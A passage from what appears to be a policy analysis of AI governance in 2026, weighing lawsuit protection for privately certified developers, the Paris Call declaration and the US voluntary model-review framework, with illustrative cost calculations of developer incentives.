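There is a reasonable case for protecting AI developers from lawsuits if they obtain private certification. Governments struggle to hire people who can test advanced models, while private verifiers could pay more and update their tests faster. Developers would also know in advance what precautions are expected of them, whereas at present a court may decide this years after an accident. Protection from lawsuits would also be a large enough reward to attract companies. Under the Cyber Trust Mark for connected devices, by contrast, manufacturers must pay for certification and remain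 exposed to lawsuits.

The main objection, which critics made to Anthropic's draft audit bill, is that developers would choose lenient verifiers. Under such a law, a lenient verifier's certificate would give the same legal protection as a strict one's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this protection is worth $40 million a year to a developer. A strict verifier charges $5 million and demands changes that cost $10 million, so the developer gains $25 million. A lenient verifier charges $1 million and demands no changes, so the developer gains $39 million.

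The state could threaten to cancel a careless verifier's licence and the protection that came with it. If *r* is the yearly chance of this, the lenient certificate is worth, in millions of dollars,

40(1 − *r*) − 1 = 39 − 40*r*

This falls below 25 only when *r* is above 35 per cent. The state would have to catch lenient verifiers in more than one year out of three, which would require much of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to supply.

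A weaker form of protection might work better. The law could presume that a certified developer was careful, but let an injured person overturn that presumption by showing that the verifier did its job badly. A lenient verifier's certificate would then be worth less in court. If its value fell to $15 million while the strict verifier's stayed at $40 million, the developer would gain $14 million from the lenient verifier and $25 million from the strict one. But trials would be longer, and developers would lose some of the certainty that made the scheme attractive.

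Even strict verifiers miss some problems, so under a full affirmative defence, a person harmed by a certified model could have to bear the loss unless the law also required developers to pay into a compensation fund or buy insurance.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call offers its signatories little besides reputation. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

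Promises this loose put almost no burden on a company, so the prediction was that many would sign. Only ten have, which is few even for a declaration that is a month old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but they had also signed the EU code, so we can learn little from their support about what motivates them. We can learn more from Google, which signed both EU codes, which are backed by fines, but not the Paris Call, which has no fines. Google may have had other reasons, such as the absence of the US government, but the pattern fits the view that reputation alone is a weak motive.

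The Call may still be useful if the alerts reach other developers in time to prevent a repeat of the summer's break-ins. How quickly its signatories share information could matter more than how many there are.

### The American "voluntary framework"

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

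On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

By 24 June, Meta was the only major US developer not submitting its AI for federal review, and the administration was pressing it to do so, according to Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). No other scheme in this comparison attracted nearly every major US developer so quickly.

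Suppose a new model earns $20 million a day and a government review delays its release by five days (both figures are invented). The delay would cost the developer $100 million, while a withdrawal as long as Anthropic's, 19 days, would cost $380 million. Submitting the model for review therefore pays if it lowers the chance of such a withdrawal by more than 26 percentage points. With stakes like these, a developer would think hard about refusing a review even if no statute required it and no fine applied.

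But it's unclear how much submitting a model lowers the risk. If Meta was the only holdout on 24 June, then Anthropic was already taking part, yet its models were still off the market. A developer that cannot tell what the government wants may submit its models mainly because refusing looks provocative.

The administration's AI testing framework gives developers less legal certainty than a licensing law would. Such a law would normally set out who needs a licence, what the applicant must show, how long a decision may take and where to appeal. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible, since developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. But the government could publish the rules on coverage,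 deadlines and appeals without revealing the tests. The lack of published rules may put start-ups at a disadvantage, because large companies can ask officials what they want, while start-ups may not know whom to contact.

The United States has itself complained about this kind of pressure. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU's code when the EU confirmed it in 2025. The complaint has some merit, because companies that refuse can expect more scrutiny. But a company can read the whole code before deciding whether to sign, and Meta has gone more than a year without signing and has not lost access to the European market.

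Government pressure therefore seems to get companies to take part where concern for their reputation does not, and more pressure has led more of them to do so. But they may stop cooperating when the pressure eases, and the next president can easily revoke an executive order.

The uncertainty also affects customers. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June that the United States could switch off access to its models overnight, according to Huxiu. Huxiu also reports that European companies are moving some work to Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own hardware. Those models are also much cheaper, so the June withdrawal is only part of the reason.
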